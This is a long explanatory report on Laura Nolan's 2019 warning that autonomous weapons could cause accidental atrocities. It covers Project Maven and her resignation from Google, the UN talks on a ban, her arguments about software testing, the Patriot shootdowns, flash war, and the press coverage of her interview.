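# Laura Nolan's 2019 warning that autonomous weapons could cause accidental atrocities

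## Project Maven, Nolan's resignation and the campaign against autonomous weapons, 2017–2019

In September 2019 the Guardian published an interview with Laura Nolan, an Irish software engineer who had left Google the year before over its work for the US military. She warned that weapons able to choose their own targets could accidentally kill civilians on a large scale or start a war, and she called for a treaty to ban them. This report quotes the interview as reported by Business Insider and other outlets.

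Her argument depends on whether a person or a machine picks the target. The human operators of a remotely piloted drone choose the target and decide to fire. Software that analyses the drone's footage marks people, vehicles or buildings for a human analyst to assess before the operators make that decision. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without a specific human command. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots".

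Nolan's definition is similar. In *Why tech workers should oppose Killer Robots*, an August 2019 essay for the campaign she had joined, she described weapons that "can strike without a direct human decision to attack". She distinguished such weapons from AI, though she expected many of them to use AI to recognise targets. She also doubted that having a human in the loop is enough of a safeguard. People tend to trust a computer's suggestion over their own judgement, a habit known as automation bias, and she pointed to the Patriot missile system, where operators' overconfidence was reportedly a factor in several friendly-fire incidents. If an officer approves whatever the software proposes, the human decision is a formality. Campaigners therefore ask for "meaningful human control", meaning that a person with enough time and information must decide on each use of force.

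### What Maven did

Project Maven began on 26 April 2017, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Bob Work signed the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). American drones were collecting far more video than analysts could watch. Work told the new team to start with algorithms that would detect and classify objects in that video and raise alerts, in support of the campaign against Islamic State.

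Later that year the team's chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, explained the plan at a conference, which the Department of Defense covered in *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. The immediate focus was 38 classes of objects. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, and he said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

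Maven, as Work set it up, analysed footage and was not an autonomous weapon. But Cukor said that people and computers would work together "to increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects", which makes it hard to treat the software as neutral office automation. In March 2018, the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wrote to the heads of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. According to the campaign's *Rise of the tech workers*, the coalition warned that identifying objects could quickly blur into identifying "targets" as a basis for lethal force.

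Google started on its Maven contract in late 2017 and kept quiet about it. Managers later told staff that it was worth "only" $9 million, but according to The Intercept (2019), leaks showed that senior executives thought it could bring in $250 million a year. Nolan thought they also hoped to win JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth about $10 billion.

### Nolan's part in it

Nolan was a site reliability engineer, someone who keeps very large computer systems running by finding where they are likely to fail, fixing what they can in advance, and dealing with outages. On the podcast Screaming in the Cloud in 2023, she said that she spent most of her effort on avoiding the "giant production fire" that takes a company down for days. At Google she had worked on data systems for advertising and then on networks, and by late 2017 she was technical lead of a team responsible for part of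 the company's cloud infrastructure.

Nolan worked at Google for about five years, though published accounts disagree. On Google's podcast *Life of An SRE*, she gave her dates as 2013 to 2018. USENIX's *Laura Nolan*, a speaker's biography for a 2016 engineering conference, also has her at Google since 2013, and USENIX's biography for the 2017 event gives "four years". Business Insider likewise has her four years into the job by 2017. Internet Health Report (2022), a Mozilla publication that carries her fullest account of these events, mistakenly gives nine years in all.

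Nolan learned of Maven from another technical lead, in a half-hour meeting on a visit to San Francisco in late 2017. The colleague told her that a very big project was coming and that her team would have to be involved. It involved building air-gapped data centres so that Google could process classified information. An air gap, GeekWire explained, physically separates sensitive work from everything else; on an ordinary cloud service, two companies' programs may well run on the same server. When Nolan asked why Google would take on something so complex and expensive, the colleague said it was for Project Maven.

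Google had a commercial reason for the expense. Its cloud had only a "Moderate" security rating from the US government, according to Engadget's *Google staff reportedly refused to work on government security tool* (2018), while Amazon and Microsoft had products rated "High" and could compete for contracts that Google could not. Nolan's account in *Laura*, a profile on the Stop Killer Robots website, is consistent with this. She said managers wanted a higher certification so that Google could run Maven in-house instead of on the Defense Department's machines. The Sunday Business Post's *Google's Dublin workers asked to work on US drone warfare project* also reported that managers had asked her to help build a system for keeping the department's data classified.

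BNN Bloomberg (2018) reported that nine other engineers, whom its sources declined to name, refused to build the air gap. One source said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, then postponed the feature; another said only that the group had reduced the feature's scope. Current and former employees described the refusal as a catalyst for the much larger protest that followed.

Nolan told the Guardian that she had not been directly involved in the video recognition software but had realised that "I was still part of the kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Maven turned footage into data for identifying and selecting targets, and the new data centres would let Google do that on its own machines. Part of her reasoning was that whoever built them would therefore be indirectly helping to get people killed. She stressed that Maven was looking for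 people and vehicles, including civilian vehicles, rather than unambiguously military objects such as tanks.

She also held a broader view that had little to do with her particular task. In October 2018 she told The New York Times, in a feature that The Bend Bulletin also ran as *In tech, workers fight for transparency* (2018), that if the organisation was doing something she found ethically unacceptable, "then I was contributing to it". Most Google engineers, she said, would find it very difficult to be sure that their work did not contribute to such projects in some way. This is true of a company where search, maps and email share one storage system, but the argument is arguably too broad, since it would implicate nearly everyone on the payroll. The causal argument is stronger, because managers wanted something new from her team and gave Maven as the reason, rather than asking it to maintain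 shared infrastructure that the military happened to use.

Nolan objected to surveillance as well as killing. She says the people behind Maven were discussing an interface in which a user could click on a house and see a timeline of when its inhabitants came and went and whom they met. This description is hers; Work's memo covers object detection, classification and alerts at first, with "more advanced computer vision technology" to follow. Her account explains why the word "surveillance" mattered so much to her a few months later.

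### The protest and the AI principles

Word of Maven spread inside Google through an internal blog post by the engineer Liz Fong-Jones, according to an account carried by the AI Now Institute. In March 2018 Gizmodo and The Intercept made the contract public. Staff wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war", and about 4,000 had signed the letter by the end of April, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). They wanted him to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. By mid-May about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven, according to a Gizmodo report cited by Fortune (2018). Nolan, meanwhile, was raising the matter with every senior person she could reach.

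On 1 June an executive told staff that Google would not renew the contract. Six days later the company published its AI principles. It pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons, meaning technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury, or for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". In the same post, Google said it would continue working with governments and the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

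Most coverage treated this as a win for the protesters, but Nolan read the surveillance clause and resigned. She objected that no treaty or common set of rules on surveillance exists, so the "accepted norms" are whatever the Five Eyes countries (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) choose to do. Such a clause prohibits very little, and it certainly does not rule out a system for tracking everyone in a district from the air. She described a weapon as only "the tip of the spear", with a great deal of surveillance and analysis behind it, which was the part that interested Google. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, also noted that the company had not specified the norms.

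The dates support her explanation. The New York Times put her resignation in June 2018, and if the principles were the last straw, she left after Google had already agreed to give up Maven. (A 2019 campaign press release says she left in "early 2018", which fits neither account.) She quit because she had concluded that the company was willing to do more work of the same kind, and that she could speak about it more freely from outside. Google has since removed the weapons clause from the principles, The Next Web reported, and in 2026 it told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military, according to Fortune (2026).

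The Maven contract ran out in March 2019, but Google did not entirely end its involvement. In an email obtained by The Intercept, Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, told staff that another technology company would take over the work and use ordinary Google Cloud computing for some of it. Walker described this as consistent with the AI principles because the company would be renting basic computing, not Google's AI services. That distinction would probably matter less to anyone who shared Nolan's view of infrastructure.

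### The campaign and the talks in Geneva

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots found Nolan through the press after she spoke to The New York Times, and asked her to come to the United Nations to explain what was wrong with AI weapons. In November 2018 she spoke at its briefing for diplomats in Geneva. She has described the campaign as mostly lawyers, disarmament experts and philosophers, with a few technologists, so her years of experience with failures in large computer systems made her a useful recruit. By August 2019 the campaign was offering her to journalists as a spokesperson.

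The campaign began in 2012 and nearly doubled in the year to August 2019, to 113 organisations in 57 countries. That month its coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, set out its aims in *Statement to the CCW Consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (Wareham, 2019). She called for a treaty to keep meaningful human control over selecting and engaging targets, with positive obligations on states as well as prohibitions. She said that guiding principles and other measures short of new law would not be enough. Such a treaty would probably not have covered Maven in its original form, because people still chose the targets. Nolan's arguments against Maven and against autonomous weapons are separate, and someone could accept either without the other. They are connected by the worry that software which picks out objects for an analyst today will later pick out targets for a weapon.

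The campaign was addressing the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty made up of a general framework and protocols that each cover a particular type of weapon. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* counts five protocols at present, and members can negotiate more. The members had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014, and in December 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts on the subject. Under its UN mandate, the group works and adopts its reports by consensus, so any one state can block a text that all the others want.

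The best record of the August 2019 session is by Ray Acheson of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, who openly supports a ban. Acheson (2019), in *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7*, describes a final meeting that lasted until 3.08 on the morning of 22 August. The United States, Russia, France and Britain objected to any reference to "human control", and the session's report instead used "consideration of the human element". France's objection was odd, since its own armed forces minister had used the phrase "human control" approvingly earlier in the year. The American delegation said it was open to discussing human control in future. Acheson infers that the objectors were stalling because they were already developing such weapons. The stated position of Russia and the United States, as Wareham relayed it to Benson in *A.I. experts say killer robots are the next 'weapons of mass destruction'*,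 was that it was "premature" to consider a ban.

The group agreed on eleven guiding principles, one more than the year before. According to PAX (2019), a Dutch member of the campaign, the earlier ten already affirmed that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons and that humans must keep responsibility for them, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principles imposed no new obligations. The group also recommended two more years of talks. Jordan's declaration during the session brought the number of states in favour of a ban to 29, but the group decided by consensus, so the count did not affect the outcome.

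Wareham had already told the delegates that the campaign was looking at the UN General Assembly and other routes to a treaty. The CCW's full membership met in November and endorsed the principles but, the Arms Control Association reported, could not agree to begin negotiating a legal instrument. The Guardian published its interview with Nolan between the two meetings.

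## The September 2019 warning: how autonomous weapons could kill by accident

Nolan talked to the Guardian mainly about accidents. Robitzki, in *Former Google Engineer*, quoted her fear that autonomous weapons would do "calamitous things that they were not originally programmed for". Most of her examples were fairly ordinary surprises. In Business Insider's account, a weapon might encounter unexpected radar signals, unusual weather, or people carrying guns to hunt. She said a machine lacks the "discernment or common sense" a person would bring to such a situation. In Computing's *Autonomous weapons could 'accidentally' start the next world war, warns ex-Google engineer*, she asks how a machine flying on its own would tell an 18-year-old combatant from an 18-year-old hunting rabbits.

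She also said that armies can only properly test these weapons by deploying them in a combat zone. She wondered whether Russia was doing so in Syria, but offered no evidence. She thought the danger would grow if armies deployed hundreds or thousands of the machines. At worst, she warned, even one of them might accidentally blow up a nuclear power station, commit "mass atrocities" or start a "flash war", in which automated systems fight faster than people can intervene. The power station example is the least developed, and the outlets that repeated it did not explain how it could happen. But a single weapon could cause such an accident by mistaking a reactor building for a military target.

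Nolan wanted the ban to resemble the one on chemical weapons. According to Computing, she made an exception for guided missiles and missile defences, on the grounds that they are "under full human control and someone is ultimately accountable".

Nolan's radar example resembled a weapon that already existed, Israel's Harpy drone, which searched for enemy radars by itself and dived into them. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, who helped to write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, compared the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. He explained that a HARM flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, so a faulty sensor has little time to find something else. A Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours, and its operators need to know only roughly where the radars are. The same fault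 is therefore more dangerous in a Harpy. The comparison also helps explain why Nolan made an exception for guided missiles, since the person who fires one has normally chosen the target.

The hunters are a harder problem, because the weapon could kill them even if its sensors worked perfectly. A camera could correctly identify a young man with a rifle, but killing him would still be wrong if he was hunting. A person might guess why he has the rifle from his dog or the time of year.

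### Why testing runs out

Nolan had set out most of the engineering argument a month before the interview, in her August essay for the campaign. She began with the fact that software has "state", which is everything a program holds in memory at a given moment. State changes as the program runs and affects what it does next. Testers usually start a program afresh from a known state. She called this a kludge, or clumsy workaround, because it does not let them see all the ways the program can behave later.

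Each extra variable multiplies the number of possible states. A program with 30 yes-or-no variables has 2³⁰ possible states, about 1.07 billion, and a computer that tested a million of them a second would finish in 18 minutes. With 60 such variables there are 2⁶⁰ states, about 1.15 quintillion, and the same computer would need about 36,500 years. A real weapon's software has far more than 60 variables, and many hold numbers rather than yes or no.

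This arithmetic somewhat overstates the difficulty, because engineers do not test safety-critical software by trying every state. They can group states that should behave alike, or prove mathematically that a program never does certain things. Nolan accepted that methods for safety-critical software exist, but she claimed that research on applying them to autonomous systems was in its infancy and that the problem "may well be unsolvable".

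The record of large software projects gives her some support. Scharre reported that NASA got the errors in the space shuttle's code down to zero, but the shuttle had only about 500,000 lines and the work took teams of engineers. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines. At the best rate he gave for rigorously tested software, 0.1 errors per thousand lines, it would have about 2,000 errors, most of them presumably harmless. But on their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers as they crossed the international date line. Anyone could have foreseen that crossing, but testing had missed the problem. Even flawless code does only what it was specified to do, and nobody has written a specification that reliably separates hunters from insurgents.

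Using AI to recognise targets adds a different kind of error. Engineers train such a system on examples, and Nolan warned that it tends to do badly in conditions unlike those it was trained for, or when people try to fool it. Both are normal in war. Scharre described an experiment by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune in which image-recognition networks classified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. A human sentry makes mistakes too, but an officer can usually predict them. Nolan added that modern AI cannot explain its decisions in terms people can understand, so a supervisor who doubts a target has little basis for judging whether the system is right.

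Her argument about hacking is less clear-cut. She pointed out that attackers have broken into remotely piloted drones and even air-gapped computers, and that a change in an autonomous weapon's behaviour may go unnoticed because nobody is directly controlling it. But a weapon that needs no radio link to an operator also gives attackers one less way in. Altmann and Sauer (2017) listed this among the attractions of autonomy in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, although they favour a ban.

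### One fault in a thousand weapons

Nolan's remark about hundreds or thousands of machines combines two different risks, which a hypothetical example can help separate. Suppose that each weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking the wrong target on a given day, and that the weapons fail independently. The chance of at least one failure among *n* weapons that day is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, or about 0.1% for 10 weapons and 9.5% for 1,000. A bigger fleet makes an accident much more likely, but the accident will nearly always involve a single weapon.

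But identical weapons run the same software, so they share its bugs. Suppose instead that each day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a condition that triggers the same bug in every weapon. A fleet of 1,000 would still average 0.1 failures a day, but all 1,000 weapons would attack the wrong targets on one day in 10,000, on average, and none would on the other days. If the weapons failed independently, the chance of even ten failing on any given day would be about 1 in 40 quadrillion.

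Real fleets would fall somewhere in between, since a storm or a strange radar signal reaches only the weapons near it. Still, an accidental atrocity on the scale Nolan feared depends much more on shared faults than on the number of weapons. Scharre made the same point by comparing machines with soldiers. People in the same situation come to different conclusions, so thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

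### The Patriot shootdowns and the missile-defence exemption

Nolan's example of automation bias is the Patriot, an American air and missile defence system. Its crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

On 24 March a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that attacks radars. The electronic system that should have identified the aircraft as friendly failed. The battery needed a person's approval to fire, but the operator accepted the classification and approved the shot, which killed the crew. According to Scharre, an internal Army investigation later criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question".

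Commanders then kept the batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April one battery falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference, perhaps from other radars nearby. The operator brought the battery to "ready" in case it had to fire. It was in an automatic mode, so it fired at once, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The accident closely resembles the example Nolan gave sixteen years later, of an unexpected radar signal.

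The two aircraft made up 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. But the system did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles threatening the areas it defended, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. With about 60 batteries in the field and 41,000 coalition flights, even a very unlikely failure had millions of chances to occur.

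These cases only partly support Nolan's claim that real testing has to happen in combat. The identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it, so the failure there was in not acting on test results. The false missile track is better evidence for her claim, because crews in the field may have set up their radars in a way the designers had not planned for. The military was also slow to apply the lesson about operators. A decade later, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, still judged Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements.

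The Patriot is also hard to reconcile with Nolan's exemption for missile defences. She told the Guardian that these systems are under full human control, yet her essay cites the Patriot to show that a person's final approval may be worth very little. The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic", and on 2 April the operator did not know, or had forgotten, that bringing the battery to "ready" would make it fire. If a system must be under "full human control" to be exempt, the ban would cover Patriot in its automatic mode and many similar defences. Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons at the UN*, counted more than 30 countries with systems that can engage incoming rockets, mortar rounds or missiles under human supervision, because there is too little time for a person to approve each shot.

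Altmann and Sauer offer a better reason for treating missile defences differently. These systems are fixed in place or mounted on a ship or trailer, fire at objects rather than people, and repeat a narrow set of programmed actions within tight limits. That reason would exempt most of the systems Nolan wanted to exempt, without relying on the false claim that operators are in full control. It is still imperfect, since Patriot was supposed to be firing at missiles when it killed three airmen. But people were watching, and they halted the system once they saw it going wrong. Scharre thought that a Patriot that nobody could stop could have shot down far more friendly aircraft.

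### Flash war

Nolan took the idea of a flash war from a years-old debate. The idea is modelled on the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by nearly 10% within minutes. In the usual account, a mutual fund set a program to sell a large number of futures contracts as fast as possible, and it sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken about five hours. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and almost immediately sold them on, the price plunged, and alarmed buyers withdrew. Investigators have since disputed how much each part contributed, and US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. The exchange's software stopped the fall in the futures by pausing trading for five seconds, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

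The mechanism is clearer in a much more trivial case from 2011, when two Amazon booksellers used programs to price the same textbook on fly genetics. One program set its price at 1.27059 times the rival's, and the other set its price at 0.9983 times the first's. Each rule made some sense alone, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 every round. A book that started at $100 would pass $23 million after 52 rounds, and the real one reached $23.6 million.

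The bookselling story comes from Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (2015), an essay by Alexander Velez-Green and one of the earliest uses of the phrase "flash war". He was then a research intern in a programme that Scharre directed at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. That same month, Scharre and two colleagues presented the flash-crash comparison to diplomats at the CCW. Scharre also wrote of a "flash war" in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), a year before Nolan's interview. CNAS therefore did the most to develop the analogy, though it may not have been the first to draw it. The philosopher Peter Asaro had told The Daily Beast (2013) that competing autonomous systems "can escalate quickly and unpredictably". He also cited the flash crash as a warning in Stanford CIS's undated *Keep 'Killer Robots' off the Battlefield,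 Canada Urged*. Asaro co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Nolan later joined, so she may well have come across the idea there.

In the military version, two countries in a crisis station swarms of armed drones close to each other. Altmann and Sauer supposed that one side's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or that a drone makes a sudden movement. The other side's software has a fraction of a second to respond and may be programmed to attack before it loses its own drones. The countries can't test beforehand how the two systems will interact, because neither will show the other its code. Scharre pointed out that nobody can call a time-out in a war, as a regulator can by halting trading on a stock exchange.

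The proposed remedy is a "human circuit breaker", a person who must approve any escalation. Its advocates cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a computer's report of five American missiles was a false alarm. But the physicist Mark Gubrud argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* that the weapons may already be fighting by the time someone has sorted out a false alarm.

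All of this is an argument from analogy, with evidence from markets. Automation can also calm a crisis. Scharre and colleagues noted that automatic missile defences may reduce the incentive to attack. Nolan's treaty might not prevent a flash war, because leaders can also escalate by acting on fast, faulty advice from a computer. Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), imagined a flash war that ends in a limited nuclear exchange between the United States and China, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons.

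### Would machines do less harm than soldiers?

Nolan compared machines with a person who has common sense, but soldiers are often tired, frightened or angry, and some commit atrocities on purpose. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, names the roboticist Ronald Arkin as the main advocate of the view that engineers may eventually program autonomous weapons to follow the laws of war scrupulously. The US government took a similar position in a paper to the CCW. A machine would not take revenge, and because it has no instinct for self-preservation, it could hold its fire until it was surer of its target.

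Real cases support both sides. In April 1999 an American crew was steering a missile towards a suspected radar in Serbia when the picture sharpened and they saw what looked like a church. With about three seconds left, the weapons officer diverted it into an empty field. But humans also made the decisions throughout in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Gubrud partly blamed the crew's reliance on complex automated systems under pressure, and *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the incident as one of four cases linking military accidents to how armed forces buy and develop software.

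Suppose Arkin is right about the average. Extending the invented figures, suppose a soldier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly attacking someone on a given day and a machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance. A thousand soldiers would then average one wrongful attack a day, and a thousand machines one every ten days. Anyone who cares only about the total should choose the machines, even if a shared bug makes their errors happen together. To disagree, Nolan has to argue either that a thousand wrongful attacks in one day are worse than the same number spread over years, or that nobody can know the machine's error rate in advance. The first is plausible if the attacks could start a war. Her argument about testing was meant to establish the second, which seems stronger because an army that cannot measure the risk has no good basis for saying that its machines are safer.

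Better technology may reduce some of that uncertainty. The think tank CNAS said in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) that arguments for a ban "based on the state of technology today make little sense", and suggested that the sensors that let a self-driving car avoid pedestrians might be useful in war. This is a fair objection to Nolan's points about object recognition, but it has less force against the problems of shared software or an enemy's secret code, which better sensors do not change.

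Other critics think existing safeguards are enough. *AI and Autonomy in War*, from the American defence research organisation CNA, concluded that the dangers people commonly fear pose a low real risk of civilian casualties and friendly fire, partly because armed forces use weapons within a larger process for delivering force. That process can catch many errors before launch. It helps less with a weapon that spends hours looking for targets, because whoever launches it can study the area but cannot know who will walk into it later.

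International law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons. Scharre thought some autonomous weapons could already meet the legal standard, for instance undersea, where there are no civilians. Nolan's proposed outright ban would prohibit those too, which is a real drawback. But Altmann and Sauer observed that only a few states carry out Article 36 reviews and none has to share the results, so a government worried about a neighbour's weapons would have to trust the neighbour's testing.

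## How the press and readers received the interview

Other outlets soon covered the Guardian's interview, most without adding much. Computing, Futurism and the Daily Express quoted only Nolan, so their readers did not learn whether an officer or a weapons engineer found her examples realistic. On 4 October, Messier (2019) was still summarising the interview for a trade site in *Why Autonomous Battle Robots May Not Be a Good Thing After All*. The article's warning that autonomous weapons "may one day become 'killer robots'" is muddled, because campaigners use the two terms for the same thing.

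Business Insider added background, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Ex-Google Engineer Says That Robot Weapons May Cause Accidental Mass Killings*. It mentioned a US Navy ship that could sail itself for months without a crew, and Israeli drones that could find and attack targets but still needed a person's approval. It also said that no country had yet said it was working on fully autonomous weapons, which is hard to reconcile with Israel's Harpy, a weapon that already chose its own radar targets.

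The Daily Express's *AI apocalypse* had the most lurid headline but quoted Nolan at the greatest length. Unlike Computing and Futurism, it printed her statement that advanced weapons should be under meaningful human control, "otherwise they have to be banned". In Futurism, Robitzki paraphrased her as wanting a human finger on the trigger at all times. This is a weaker demand than meaningful human control, since the Patriot operator who approved the shot at the British Tornado had a finger on the trigger.

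Several outlets also misreported her part in Maven. The Daily Express said her team had to build the AI that distinguished people from objects, then quoted her saying that she was not directly involved in that work. Computing called Maven "a part of Google", although it was a Pentagon programme. Her argument about testing came from her work in site reliability, but these mistakes make her sound like someone who had built military AI and was now revealing its flaws.

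The Express made a different mistake in Google's favour, reporting that a UN panel of AI experts had found the company to be following best practice. The experts in Geneva were government delegations, who were not there to rate companies. The finding probably came from PAX, which published a survey of technology companies that August.

### From a flash war to a world war

Computing warned in its headline that autonomous weapons could accidentally start "the next world war", but in the quotation printed underneath, Nolan spoke of a "flash war". The term refers to a war's speed and implies nothing about its size. Two groups of drones could fight a flash war over an empty stretch of sea and finish before anyone on shore noticed. For that to become a world war, governments would have to retaliate, and their allies would probably have to join in. Such escalation is possible, and the flash war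 that three American officers imagined in 2018 ended in a limited nuclear exchange. But the reports of the interview do not show Nolan arguing to the Guardian that a flash war could escalate this way, and Computing did not make that argument either.

Nolan herself used stronger language a few weeks later in an interview with the Daily Star. The Russian outlet Sputnik reported the interview on 13 October under the headline *AI-Empowered Killer Robots May Wipe Out World Cities in Just Seconds* (2019). Nolan had said that "in the worst case" a flash war could destroy one city in seconds, which the headline changed to "cities". Even her original claim is hard to believe. Drones with ordinary explosives could kill a great many people, but destroying a whole city in seconds would take nuclear weapons, and she did not explain how those would become involved.

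She also told the Daily Star that there is no way to put a circuit breaker into warfare. That goes further than Foreign Policy, which said only that battlefields lack one. But an army can program its own weapons to stop firing after a set number of shots until a person approves more, although a commander who expects to come under attack may not want that limit.

Sputnik also wrongly reported that the 3,000 or more Google employees who signed the petition had worked with Nolan on Maven. Most of them had no involvement in the project.

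### What she told Inverse

Thor Benson of Inverse interviewed Nolan after the August talks in Geneva. She had talked mainly about accidents in her Guardian interview, but she also talked to Benson about people who would use the weapons on purpose.

Nolan told Benson that a despot would find it easier to have "a small cadre of engineers" control a fleet of weapons than to keep troops in line. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd needs many soldiers to cooperate, and soldiers sometimes refuse or change sides. Autonomous weapons would greatly reduce the number of people who have to agree, but each of them would matter more, since a single engineer might be able to disable the whole fleet. Engineers can refuse too, as the group at Google did when they would not build the air gap, and they at least delayed or shrank it. But they risked only their jobs, and a despot can threaten engineers with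 much worse.

This argument partly conflicts with the one about accidents. A despot needs weapons that work well enough to police a country, whereas Nolan told the Guardian that they would behave in unexpected ways. Both could be true, because a ruler who wants to terrify people may not care much if the weapons kill the wrong ones. But he would care if they attacked his own guards, so the same unreliability that endangers civilians would put off some of the despots she was worried about, though probably not all.

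She also called autonomous weapons "potential weapons of mass destruction" and said they should become taboo, as chemical and biological weapons are. The comparison makes sense if it is about scale, since a few people could kill thousands without the help of thousands of others. It works less well as a guide to what governments will accept, because a taboo is harder to establish against a weapon that its supporters describe as humane. Poison gas drifts with the wind and is hard to aim, while the makers of autonomous weapons can promise that theirs will be more precise than soldiers.

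Nolan said that governments that want the weapons anyway would gain only a brief advantage, because many other countries would soon build or buy them. She cited remotely piloted drones, which a few states had at first and which then spread widely. This is a good reason to join a treaty that rivals will also obey, but without one, a government that expects its rivals to get the weapons has a reason to get them first. In the same article, Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots acknowledged that Russia's support would be necessary. She took some encouragement from landmines, which the United States had largely stopped using without ever signing the treaty against them.

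Benson's article also raised the possibility of machines that hunt people by ethnicity. Nolan had told him that she lost sleep over research such as a 2018 paper in the journal WIREs on software that identifies people from certain ethnic groups by their faces. The paper suggested using the software for border control and public security. Benson made the link to weapons in his own words and offered no evidence that anyone was trying to build them. Other campaigners made the same link. Liz O'Sullivan, who had left the AI company Clarifai in 2019 because it would not promise to stay out of autonomous weapons, told Angwin (2021) that genocide by ethnicity was one of the worst cases she could imagine. Testing would not prevent this, since the weapon would be doing what its owner wanted.

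### The argument on Slashdot

Slashdot, a technology news site, posted Business Insider's report, and the post drew 107 comments. Some technically minded readers argued with Nolan there, but the comments don't measure public opinion. When Ipsos polled adults in 26 countries in December 2018, 61% opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons.

Roughly the first half of the thread has little to do with her engineering claims. One reader complained that Google had abandoned its old motto, another replied that there is nothing unethical about developing weapons, and they were soon arguing about whether Gandhi's methods would have worked against Nazi Germany. A long digression followed on whether aikido includes punching. Nolan objected to one kind of weapon, was content for armies to keep guided missiles, and was not asking anyone to be a pacifist. Slashdot's headline, like most others, emphasized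 her former employer, which may have encouraged people to argue about Google and war in general.

The later comments are more useful. One reader accepted that an accident "may" happen but asked how likely it was. He wrote that if people had judged fire only by its dangers, they would have banned it at the start of human history, and that although fire has killed countless people, it has saved far more. The complaint is fair, because Nolan gave no probabilities. She would presumably answer that testing cannot supply them. But if nobody can measure the risk, she cannot know that it is high either. Her case then depends on who has the burden of proof. Regulators expect the maker of an airliner to show that it is safe before it carries passengers, and it seems reasonable to ask at least as much of anyone who wants to deploy an autonomous weapon.

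Others brought up that week's news that an American drone strike had killed 30 farmers in Afghanistan. One asked whether AI would be more reliable than the people responsible. Another saw no reason why an autonomous aircraft couldn't make the same mistake, and added "GIGO", programmers' shorthand for "garbage in, garbage out". If the intelligence is wrong before the aircraft takes off, it may make little difference whether a person or a computer fires. The comment is useful because it draws attention to the surveillance and analysis that come before an attack, the stage at which Maven was used.

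Readers also disagreed about blame. One remembered shop and office staff telling customers that "the computer did it", and expected the owners of autonomous weapons to say the same. Another replied that nobody accepts such an excuse when an artillery shell goes astray. But a person aims the shell, whereas with an autonomous weapon the commander can blame the software and the programmers can say that the commander launched it in the wrong place. Nolan later drew attention to the British Post Office scandal, in which people trusted a computer too much. The Horizon accounting system frequently showed money missing from local branches, and the Post Office took legal action against the people who ran those branches. In her profile for Stop Killer Robots, Nolan argued that Horizon gave the branch operators no way to understand the transactions or correct the errors.

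Several readers thought a ban could not work. One pointed out that anybody can buy a small circuit board that processes video and attach it to a weapon. Another estimated that a million engineers could each build a drone that flies at people's faces. A third mocked the warning by noting that chlorine can also cause mass killings, yet companies still deliver it to swimming pools. But the chlorine example supports Nolan's side. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits the use of chlorine as a weapon but allows it in pools, which shows that a treaty can ban a use without banning the ingredients.

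Cheating is a more serious problem. One commenter recalled that Russia had developed smallpox as a weapon despite a treaty, because it did not believe the Americans had stopped their own work. Autonomy would be even harder to check. Inspectors can look for a factory or a stockpile, but the same drone may be legal or illegal depending on its software, and its owner could change the software in minutes.

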